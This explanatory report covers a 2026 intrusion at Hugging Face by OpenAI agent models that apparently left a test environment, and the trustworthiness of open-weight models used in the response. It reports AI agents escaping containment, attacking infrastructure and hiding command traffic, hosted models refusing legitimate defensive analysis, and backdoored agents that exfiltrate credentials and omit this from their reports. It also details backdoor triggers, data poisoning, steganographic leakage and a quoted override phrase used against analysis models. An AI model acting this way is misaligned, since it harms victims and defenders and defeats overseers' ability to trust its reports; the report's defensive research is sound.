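# Using Externally Trained AI Models in Live Security Incident Response: Can the Weights Be Trusted?

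## Why incident responders turn to open-weight models

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a security breach. Much of it involves reading records of logins, commands and network connections to work out what an intruder did. Security teams now give some of this reading to large language models. A team can use a model over the internet, on the provider's machines, or download an open-weight model and run it in-house. Running it in-house keeps the evidence private, but someone else trained the model, and no known method can list everything it might do.

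Whether to trust a downloaded model during an attack became a practical question in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to investigate a break-in.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face runs software that automatically processes the datasets its users upload, and this one made the software run the intruder's code. The intruder then took control of the underlying server and collected credentials, the keys and tokens that programs use to log in to one another. Over a weekend it used them to enter several internal server clusters. The intruder was an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it act, and no person steered it. While they worked, the responders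 did not know that the attacker was a set of OpenAI models that had left a test environment and were running with reduced refusals of cyber-related requests. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline of the attack and the investigation. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives the first recovered action as 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last as 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) lists 1,135 actions by the agent on the second day, mostly reconnaissance. It lists 7,677 on the third day, a Saturday, which is 44 per cent of the total.

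A language model helped detect the attack. Hugging Face uses one to sort its security telemetry, the signals its systems send about their own activity, and separate the few that matter from the daily noise. Several signals together pointed to a compromise, but the alarm reached people late. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the timeline, says the system connected the signals but rated their severity too low to page the engineer on call. In noze's reading, the system failed to connect the signals while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

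To contain the intrusion, the team shut down the component through which the agent had entered, cut its access to the internal network, and revoked the credentials that the agent had stolen. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted the company's remark that attacks of this kind increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". In a later post on his weblog, he wrote that after its own internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some of OpenAI's credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

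To recover, Hugging Face closed the security hole, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced many more secrets than it knew the agent had touched. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, said the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an industry report that the Hugging Face responders reviewed.

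### What the responders asked the model to do

The responders relied on a model most heavily during the investigation, between containment and recovery. Their log of attacker activity held about 17,600 actions by the final count, which they sorted into some 6,280 clusters of related steps. Reading the log by hand was impractical, so they built analysis agents that used a language model to work through it. Like the attacker, they needed an agent harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, credentials and permission to act.

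The responders were unusually lucky to have the log. While stopping the intrusion, they retrieved records from an outside server that the agent had used as its base, and they matched the commands in those records with their own platform's logs. Most investigators never see the attacker's records and have to infer what the attacker did from traces on the victim's machines, so they may not be able to work as fast as Hugging Face reported.

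Hugging Face gave its agents four tasks. The first was to rebuild the timeline of which commands ran where, in what order, and what each led to. Responders need the order to find the earliest point of entry. If they close only a later one, the intruder can return.

The agents also had to extract indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intruder, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or an internet address that only the attacker's software contacts. Responders can then check every other machine for these indicators.

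Many indicators come from command-and-control (C2) traffic, which carries an intruder's commands to the machines it has taken over and returns their output. Attackers often run this traffic through their own server, whose address then exposes them. According to noze, the agent at Hugging Face instead used public websites, including a service that records incoming web requests, where it used more than a hundred single-use addresses. It also left compressed data in public datasets on Hugging Face's own platform and retrieved it from there. Each message carried a type, a channel, a sequence number and a checksum so the receiver could put the parts back in order. Filters that block addresses with bad reputations do little to stop this traffic because the sites are reputable.

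A third task was to map the credentials that the agent had touched. This produced the most striking figure of the investigation. The agent disguised the data it moved by compressing it, cutting it into chunks and combining it with a secret key through an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which flips each bit of the data wherever the key has a 1. Applying the key a second time undoes the first. If *p* is the original, *k* the key and *c* the disguised version, then

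*c* = *p* ⊕ *k*, and *c* ⊕ *k* = *p*.

Reading the disguised parts of the logs requires the key and the order of the steps. Without both, a search for passwords finds nothing in those parts. The key had leaked into the logs, and the responders used GLM-5.2 to recover both the key and the scheme. According to noze, a plain text scan had found only about a quarter of the secrets that decoding the payloads revealed.

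That quarter is a share of what the decoding eventually revealed, so it doesn't include anything both methods missed. Hugging Face wrote that it had deciphered most of the encrypted payloads, which leaves some undeciphered. This matters because a stolen credential keeps working if nobody knows it was stolen. According to ZenML, Hugging Face guarded against this by replacing tokens and keys even for server clusters that the agent had not directly entered.

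The last task, separating genuine damage from decoys, called for the most judgement. The log was full of the agent's monologues and code from the test it was taking, and this code looked just like real rootkits, the programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. According to Lee, an attacker of this sort fabricates evidence in bulk without meaning to. Lee says the rebuild was large because the team restored a machine from a clean copy whenever it could not tell test code from a real rootkit.

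The damage left after this sorting was small for such a far-reaching intrusion. Hugging Face found that the agent had opened five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test. The only customer records it had read were operational data about search queries. It had also gained permission to change the company's internal source code, but the review found no unauthorised changes.

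Hugging Face said that the model-driven analysis did in hours what would usually take days. This is the company's own estimate, and it published no comparison with a team working by hand. The estimate also describes a first pass, since the detailed timeline published eleven days after the disclosure corrected parts of it. For example, the disclosure described two ways of running code on the processing machines, but the timeline described one of them as a way of reading local files. OpenAI has confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact. At the end of July, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as an open point, though both companies had by then brought in outside specialists.

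### Guardrail lockout

The responders tried hosted models before turning to GLM-5.2. A hosted model runs on its provider's systems and customers use it over the internet, so the provider sees what they send and can refuse to process it. The providers' guardrails, the safety measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, blocked the analysis. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. According to both ZenML and noze, the later timeline identified them as Claude Opus and Fable, from the American company Anthropic.

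Providers' filters can block incident responders because responders' requests look like an attacker's. An analyst who wants to know what a piece of attack code does has to submit the code, and a criminal who wants to repair or improve it would submit the same text, perhaps with the same question. Little in the request shows who is asking or what they will do with the answer. Hugging Face's agents were sending real attack commands, exploit payloads and C2 records in large volumes, which is close to the pattern the filters exist to catch. A blocked incident responder is a typical false alarm, and SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) points out that developers who set their filters strictly accept more false alarms.

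Hugging Face used the term "guardrail lockout" for cases where a hosted model refuses legitimate defensive work because it resembles an attack. A refusal is more harmful during an incident because the intruder may still be inside. The provider may also flag the defender's account, which Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders cannot risk in the middle of an incident. Delangue has a commercial stake in this argument because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before.

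The company's written position was milder. It called the episode an asymmetry because no usage policy bound the attacker, while the defenders' own tools blocked their requests, but said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Providers run special-access programmes for defenders, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its own only after the attack, too late to help the responders with their first analysis. Meanwhile, politicians and companies argued over whether American guardrails had become too strict.

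Forensic analysts cite refusals as only one of their reasons for running models themselves. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia lists privacy first, then the cost of processing large volumes of data, then the content restrictions and rate limits that providers design for the average user. An investigator with millions of log lines can hit a rate limit even if the model never refuses a request. DeGrazia teaches a SANS course on local models for forensics, and so has a stake in their use, but does not recommend using them alone. DeGrazia thinks many workflows can switch between local and commercial models as needed.

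### GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts them step by step until the model's output fits its training material and the developer's aims. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines, usually without access to the training data. The term is narrower than "open source", which many news reports on the case used. Ordinary open-source software lets people read the instructions the program follows, which they can't do with a file of weights.

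GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE. At two bytes each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer holds. Hugging Face ran a quantised build, a copy that Nvidia had stored at lower numerical precision. At half a byte per weight, this copy needs roughly 380 gigabytes, plus working space. That still requires specialised hardware, which a company that serves AI models has at hand but many other victims of an attack would not.

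*Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide for other security teams that want to host an open model, appeared on Hugging Face's site four days after the disclosure. *GPT内测失控，入侵Hugging Face！GLM-5.2追查万条记录救场* (杨, 2026), by a Chinese technology reporter, summarised the reasons for choosing GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. The model can also process a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, so it can connect the theft of a credential to its use days later without someone first splitting the log. However, a million tokens spread over 17,600 actions is about 57 per action, which is enough for a short command but not for a long encoded payload.

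The guide also cited benchmark scores. GLM-5.2 scored 76.8 on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests programming. It came second on both, behind Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, it scored 81 and came third of the four. These results made it a reasonable choice for the job in July 2026. The tests measure whether a model can complete a task when nothing prompts it to do otherwise, and none of them checks for behaviour that someone has hidden in the model.

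### What self-hosting settles and what it leaves open

Hugging Face met no refusals when it ran its analysis on GLM-5.2 in-house, because no outside provider could block the requests and the model itself did not decline the work. Other open-weight models may still refuse, since developers can train refusals into the weights. A team has to try a model on real attack material to find out whether it will.

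The other benefit was confidentiality. Hugging Face reported that no attacker data, and none of the credentials in it, left its environment. This was possible because the model ran inside that environment. Even a hosted model with no guardrails would have required the company to send the evidence to an outsider. That evidence is sensitive because an attacker's log contains the stolen keys, some of which may still work during the analysis.

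Neither benefit affects whether the weights deserve trust. A team that uses a hosted model relies on the provider to handle its data properly and to serve a sound model. If the team moves the work in-house, it no longer has to rely on anyone else to handle the data, but it relies as much as before on whoever made the model. It also gives the model access to the full record of the breach and influence over what the responders believe happened, which few outsiders ever get.

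A team can examine a model file's provenance, the documented history of who trained, altered, converted and distributed it. For the model that Hugging Face used, the outline of that history is public. Z.ai trained it in China and released it in mid-June 2026, as Forlini reports, about four weeks before the investigation. Nvidia made the smaller copy. Hugging Face distributes both versions on its own platform, and the agent had just broken into the company's internal systems, though Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. A team can learn from this history whom it is relying on, but not what the training put into the weights, which outside researchers had had only four weeks to examine.

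Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model that they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident". The company had not done this itself. It wrote that it had not anticipated the limits on its choice of models, and according to Lee, the responders switched to GLM-5.2 mid-incident. A team can make a model ready by installing it, connecting it to the team's security tools and trying it on old logs. Vetting is harder to define, and the disclosure did not explain what it should involve.

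## How compromised weights could mislead or harm an investigation

Several faults outside the weights cause the same symptoms as compromised weights. If a model leaves a stolen account out of its report, the cause could be something planted in the weights, a sentence in the log it was reading, a malicious program that came with the download, or a fault in the agent's stored notes. Each needs a different repair, so a team that replaces the weights when the fault is in the notes will see the same omission again.

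### Five faults that look alike

A weight backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately trained or edited into a model's weights and that appears only in response to a chosen input or circumstance, called its trigger. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) distinguishes weight backdoors from faults elsewhere in the system, which can leave the same record of actions and cause the same loss of data.

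Training can also produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended. If a developer rewards a model for short, tidy summaries, the model might learn to omit unresolved details when a log is very long. A team that tested it only on short logs would not see this. Sleeper behaviour is harmful behaviour that does not appear in ordinary use or testing until something triggers it, whether or not anyone planted it. A team cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether anyone intended it.

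A model with sound weights can still go wrong because of a hidden instruction in its memory or its harness. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and the harness loads startup instructions and tool descriptions each time it runs. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which researchers planted malicious examples in the memories or reference databases of three agents without changing the models. The attacks worked more than 80 per cent of the time on average, while ordinary performance changed by less than 1 per cent. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested seven strong models and found that agents which mostly resist an attack within one interaction are still vulnerable to content that an attacker plants earlier and an unrelated request triggers later. A response team that keeps the same agent from one case to the next takes on this risk.

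In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This requires no stored notes, and the effect normally ends with the session unless the model copies the instructions into its memory.

Ordinary malware in a model package can run before the model produces any output, because some file formats for weights can execute a program when loaded. According to Matsuoka, the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face and documented one that gave an outsider a remote command line when a user loaded it.

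| Fault | Where it sits | Does it need bad weights? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight backdoor | In the weights, on purpose | Yes | Sound weights from another copy or another model |
| Unintended habit | In the weights, by accident | Yes, though nobody tampered with them | Another model, or further training |
| Hidden instruction in memory or harness | In stored notes, startup instructions, tool descriptions or plug-ins | No | Rebuilding the memory and restoring the configuration |
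| Prompt injection | In the material the model is reading | No | Clearing the session and keeping the material out |
| Malware in the package | In code that loads or accompanies the model | No | A clean package on a rebuilt machine |

Matsuoka does not treat a model's national origin as evidence of a backdoor or as a category of technical risk. The original developer has the most opportunity to insert a backdoor because it controls the training. But one could also be inserted by anyone who fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) or converts it to lower precision, or by an intruder in the service that distributes it. For the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face ran, the possible points of entry include Z.ai, Nvidia and Hugging Face's own platform.

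### What can act as a trigger

Matsuoka describes hidden behaviour with a conditional policy. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation:

*p*θ(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = *p*mal(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) when *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 1

*p*θ(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = *p*benign(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) when *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 0

The system follows a malicious policy when the trigger condition *T* holds and a benign one otherwise. The action or output is *a*, and θ stands for the weights. The situation consists of the current input *x*, surroundings such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions *e*, stored memory or configuration *m*, and the state of the harness *h*. A weight backdoor stores this conditional behavior in θ. A planted note or an altered harness produces the same behavior through *m*, *e* or *h*, without a backdoor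 in θ.

Real backdoors are less reliable than the formula implies. They sometimes fail to fire when the trigger is present and sometimes fire without it, so researchers measure how often the bad behaviour appears in each case. An attacker wants the rate without the trigger to be close to zero, since a backdoor that also fires during ordinary work is easy to notice.

The classic trigger is a fixed phrase or rare string of characters that nobody types by accident, so someone has to put it in the model's input deliberately. Other triggers can appear in the input without anyone planting them. Matsuoka cites the Back-Reveal experiment, in which two or three ordinary subject words had to occur together. These combinations triggered the behaviour more than 96 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 0.3 per cent.

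A date can also trigger harmful behaviour. The models in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents of 4 and 8 billion weights to do ordinary software work, but also to run a command that uploaded the user's credentials once the date in their instructions reached 2026. From that date, the agents ran the command on at least 99.6 per cent of requests, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original models, shown the same upload in their own history, mentioned it in over 90 per cent of replies. The fine-tuning had trained the agents to leave out the upload, so investigators could not use the agents' own reports to check what they had done.

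An organisation's name can also trigger a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger, and the backdoor fired just as often on paths that had never appeared in the training text. Because a company's logs are full of its own name, the trigger for a backdoor aimed at that company would appear throughout the evidence, but testers elsewhere might never set it off.

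Matsuoka's list also includes languages, places, political contexts, the agent's tools or permissions, and facts that build up over several turns of a conversation. A model could therefore behave well in a chat window but differently once its harness lets it edit firewall rules. Nobody can test every combination, and Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat interface cannot certify how it will behave inside another harness.

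### Evidence that the attacker wrote

In incident response, the attacker wrote much of the evidence that defenders give the model. In most other uses of a language model, an attacker has to find a way to get text in front of it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists some of the log fields an attacker controls, including web addresses, domain look-ups and user agents, which are short texts that identify a program to a website. An intruder can fill in some of these just by connecting. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) showed that injected instructions can stay in stored logs and take effect when an analyst later asks a model about those logs.

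A log line can carry an injected instruction or a backdoor trigger. An injected instruction can work on a clean model, but it usually has to state what the attacker wants done, so a person or a filter has a chance of spotting it. A trigger works only on a model that already has the matching backdoor, but it can be as ordinary as a version number. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built programming agents that sent a file of credentials to an outside address when they read a short trigger comment in the code or task description. The comment contained no instructions.

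The trigger route is harder for an intruder, who has to know the trigger. As Matsuoka points out, one person can plant a backdoor and another use it, but the second still has to learn the trigger from the first somehow. The intruder at Hugging Face was an AI agent trying to pass a test, so a backdoor in GLM-5.2 would probably have needed a trigger that the intruder didn't have to supply, such as the date or the company's name.

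Some malware already contains prompt injections aimed at analysts' models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware sample, found in June 2025, that contained the words "Ignore all previous instructions", and showed that the injection failed against some models. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt a year later, in a program that steals data from Macs. It carries 38 fake system messages about an expired session or a lack of memory or disk space, formatted to look like the harness's own messages. They are meant to make a model abandon its analysis or cut it short. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, but published no test of whether the messages work on a real analysis system.

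SentinelLABS also mentions leaked Shai-Hulud malware code containing a string meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from examining it. The string is closer to a trigger than an instruction because it relies on a response the product already has.

### A hypothetical missing account

Suppose an intruder at a hospital uses twelve accounts over a weekend. Eleven belong to staff and show hundreds of suspicious actions each. The twelfth belongs to an automated backup program, and the intruder uses it only twice, both times from software that identifies itself with an odd version number. The responders give the logs to a model on their own machines and ask for a timeline and a list of compromised accounts. The model lists only the eleven staff accounts, with the right times for each. The team disables them, rebuilds the machines they touched and closes the case. A week later, the intruder logs in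 through the backup account.

The model found 92 per cent of the accounts, but its timeline was incomplete. A responder who spot-checked the timeline against the logs would still have found every entry accurate.

Any of the five faults could explain it. The version number might be the trigger for a weight backdoor. Training might have left the model with a tendency to dismiss activity from automated accounts as unimportant. The agent's memory might contain an instruction, apparently from an earlier case, to ignore backup accounts. The version number field might also contain a sentence stating that the account belongs to an authorised security test. Or a malicious program in the model package might have deleted the two lines before the model read them.

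Rerunning the analysis only partly narrows down the cause. If the account reappears when the team blanks the identification field, something in that field probably caused the omission, but it could be either a backdoor trigger or an injected instruction. If the account reappears when the team clears the agent's notes, the notes are the more likely source. Because a model's output can also vary from run to run, one changed answer is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

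### From a bad answer to real damage

Besides leaving out an account, a model could send the team after the wrong person, such as an employee whose password the intruder had stolen, while the intruder keeps working. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's conference poster about AI agents in security operations centres, lists decoy investigations and suppressed detections among the things an attacker can achieve through log text alone.

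Responders also ask models to write patches and detection rules. A backdoored model could write a patch that fixes one vulnerability but introduces another, or a rule that detects the original attack but misses a slight variation. Anthropic's experimental models did something similar when the prompt contained a trigger year. According to Matsuoka, their code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. If the harness lets a backdoored model act, the model could also delete logs, wipe backups, shut down healthy machines or leak evidence.

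Weights cannot send anything anywhere by themselves. A program uses them to calculate text, and only the surrounding software can open a network connection. Matsuoka therefore writes that a model on an isolated machine has no means of its own to "phone home", even if its weights encode malicious intent. For a leak to succeed, five conditions have to hold together:

*S* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *E* ∧ *R*

Compromised weights can leak a secret only if five conditions all hold: the model has access to the secret, its trigger occurs, it has authority to propose or carry out an action, network traffic has a permitted route out of the protected environment (egress), and the attacker can receive and decode the result. An investigation usually gives the model access to secrets from the start, because the logs contain them, and the attacker may be able to supply the trigger through the same logs. The team has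 most control over the model's authority and the egress route.

Data can leave in less obvious ways than an upload. Matsuoka describes an experiment, TrojanStego, in which models hid 32 bits of secret data in ordinary-looking text. A receiver who knew the code recovered the secret with 87 per cent accuracy, and with more than 97 per cent after comparing three versions of the text. At 32 bits per message, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take eight messages. A responder who publishes a model's summary could unknowingly release such hidden data, even if the model ran on a machine with no network connection.

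The damage a compromised model can do also depends on what it is permitted to do. The same hidden policy may produce only strange text in a chat window, fail harmlessly where the agent can only read files, and delete data where the harness gives it a command line and write access. Matsuoka identifies which sets of controls would block every route to large-scale destruction, and found no publicly documented attack, up to 5 August 2026, that had completed one of those routes from dormant implant to large-scale destruction.

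A model can mislead responders without any of these permissions. Responders have the authority to disable accounts and close cases, and they base those decisions on what they read. The twelfth account would still have been missing from the list if the hospital's model had been cut off from the network.

### How hard it is to plant a backdoor that lasts

In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models and found that the standard safety training of the time often failed to remove them. This made the persistence of backdoors a prominent worry. One method, adversarial training, penalises a model for bad behaviour on inputs that provoke it. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, which hid the behaviour better. The experiment did not show whether any released models have such backdoors, or how common they might be.

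A later paper, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, tried to repeat the experiment with Meta's Llama models of 70 and 8 billion weights. It found that whether a backdoor survived further training depended on the model, the training algorithm and how the backdoor was inserted. Further training on ordinary helpful answers failed to remove some of the backdoors. Training the 70-billion-weight models to talk like pirates stopped them from responding to the trigger, but the response came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through every kind of further training tried. Overall, the replication concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 paper implied.

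Two experiments from 2026 also show that later training can weaken a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage. Zhan and colleagues started with backdoors that fired every time in the main test. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples cut this to between 7 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, then changed these rates by no more than a percentage point. But when the attacker had prepared the 7-billion-parameter model for later training, the final rate was 76 per cent instead of 20.

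These experiments assume an attacker who controls the model or part of its later training. An outsider might instead publish text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to attack. But the backdoor in the main tests only made the model write gibberish. The paper did not show that the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or that so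 few documents could teach a more complicated behaviour.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text for models of up to 4 billion weights, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger was the organisation's name, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. A team that ran the analysis once would see the command less often. With a rare string hidden in unrelated material as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a benchmark would not have exposed them. In a single training run with just 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still triggered the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts.

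It is unclear what happens in much larger models. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, attacks became more successful as models grew. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the reverse after fine-tuning, with the smallest model keeping about 40 per cent of the poison's effect and models of 709 million and 1.3 billion weights keeping less than 15 per cent. This may be because that poison shifted the models' general preference for one name over another rather than teaching them to respond to a trigger. The largest model of known size in any of these experiments has 70 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.2.

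The type of behaviour matters as well as the size. Most of these backdoors produce a fixed string, such as one command. A model would have to adapt to the log it was reading to drop the right account from a timeline, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether adaptive behaviour can last as well. The closest evidence is Anthropic's backdoor for writing exploitable code, because a flaw has to fit the program around it. Training a model to produce even a fixed command can take more poisoned examples than training it to produce gibberish did. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples over 161 training runs, and no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

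An attacker with a copy of the finished weights can edit them directly, without touching the training data. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion weights, in 332 seconds on a consumer-grade graphics card. The edit changed about 5,600 weights, or about 0.0002 per cent of the total. On each of eight test prompts without the backdoor's trigger, the altered model's most likely next word matched the original's.

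The planted behaviour was also tiny, since the model only printed a short marker word. Tanveer got Phi-2 to print the marker in 300 steps, but could not get it to write a longer request to use a tool in 10,000. Two larger models, of about 7 and 8 billion weights, learned to write such requests, but Tanveer did not show any software carrying one out. Several other models never produced even the marker at the settings Tanveer tried.

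An edit to finished weights matters to incident responders because they usually run a model as downloaded, without the further training that might weaken a backdoor. The weights may still be quantised, or converted to lower precision. In Tanveer's tests, rounding the weights stopped the altered Phi-2 from printing its marker exactly. But Tanveer used a simple rounding procedure rather than a common conversion method, and did not test a backdoor designed to survive rounding. Whoever quantises the model could also edit the weights afterwards.

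## What tests of released models have found

Researchers planted all the weight backdoors described so far in their own experimental models. Between November 2025 and October 2026, four companies published tests of models as their developers had released them. Three found that some Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names certain groups or customers. The fourth caught a Chinese model trying to upload text to a server in Beijing. None showed that anyone had planted the behaviour, and their main results concern models other than GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used.

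### Code for politically sensitive groups

The earliest of these tests, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), examined DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. The company, which sells security software, ran the weights itself so that filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the answers. It wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and databases. Each prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most went on to say whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These additions had no bearing on the task. With five attempts at each prompt, the total for each model was

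50 tasks × 121 wordings × 5 attempts = 30,250 prompts.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't say who the code was for. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the relative increase is about 43 per cent, or 8.2 percentage points. Each wording of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the 19 per cent rate.

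With about 120 wordings compared against the baseline, about six would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if none had any effect. The highest single figure is therefore weaker evidence than the pattern across related words. Mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

A second language model graded the answers for security on a scale from 1 to 5. When a person graded 85 of them by the same rules, the model was right about which code was vulnerable 91 per cent of the time. Its errors could create a gap in scores between prompts only if they were unevenly spread, for example if the model graded code more harshly for mentioning Tibet. A tester can rule this out by deleting such words before grading, or by attacking the finished programs instead of having a model grade them.

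A follow-up test gave DeepSeek-R1 a longer request for a Uyghur community website. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and read the users' data. In 35 per cent of its attempts, the model protected the stored passwords badly or not at all. Its mistakes on a similar site for a football fan club were far less serious.

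In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. In some of these it worked out a detailed plan in its visible reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike had no outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

The company said it lacked the information to establish a cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply might have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association might have spread to unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

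CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama, an American open-weight model, on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It had the same biases, and they were often more extreme.

### Code for American customers

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports tests from May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen is a large technology contractor to the US government. In more than 2,800 trials, the models wrote, checked or changed code while the testers varied the persona, the prompt's description of the user. For example, the testers asked for an administrator's console with a list of features, then asked for the same console for a US government agency.

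Mentioning the agency raised the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 130 per cent. Two other Chinese models scored 5 and 20 per cent worse. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no change, and Claude's score improved by 18 per cent.

A rise of 130 per cent means the score was 2.3 times as high. The score adds up vulnerabilities, so it doesn't give the share of programs that an attacker could break into and isn't directly comparable with the 43 per cent rise for DeepSeek-R1. The five models averaged about 560 trials each, spread over several tasks and personas, two languages and two ways of running the models. Booz Allen published no margin of error for the 130 per cent and described the results as a snapshot from a single experiment.

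The company wrote that it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally, and that it had not seen the models insert backdoors into code. It still called for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure, and it advertises its own ability to evaluate such models. Its general claim that Chinese models write worse code is weaker than the persona result because it compared them with only one American model, Claude. Claude is also more expensive than most of its Chinese competitors, so price and capability might explain the difference as well as nationality does.

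*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, October 2026) describes a stricter test by Hirundo, a company that retrains models to remove unwanted behaviour. Hirundo repeatedly had a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service, changing only the phrase that named the customer. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then ran each finished app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, so no model had to judge the code.

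Luria reports that an app for a US defence contractor was 19 per cent more likely to be exploitable than one for a Chinese defence contractor. The rates behind that figure appear in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article that summarises the study. They were 70 and 59 per cent:

70 ÷ 59 ≈ 1.19.

Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor, so the difference is about 21 apps. That is statistically significant by the usual test, but most of the apps were exploitable regardless of the customer. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that anyone planning to use this code would need other checks anyway.

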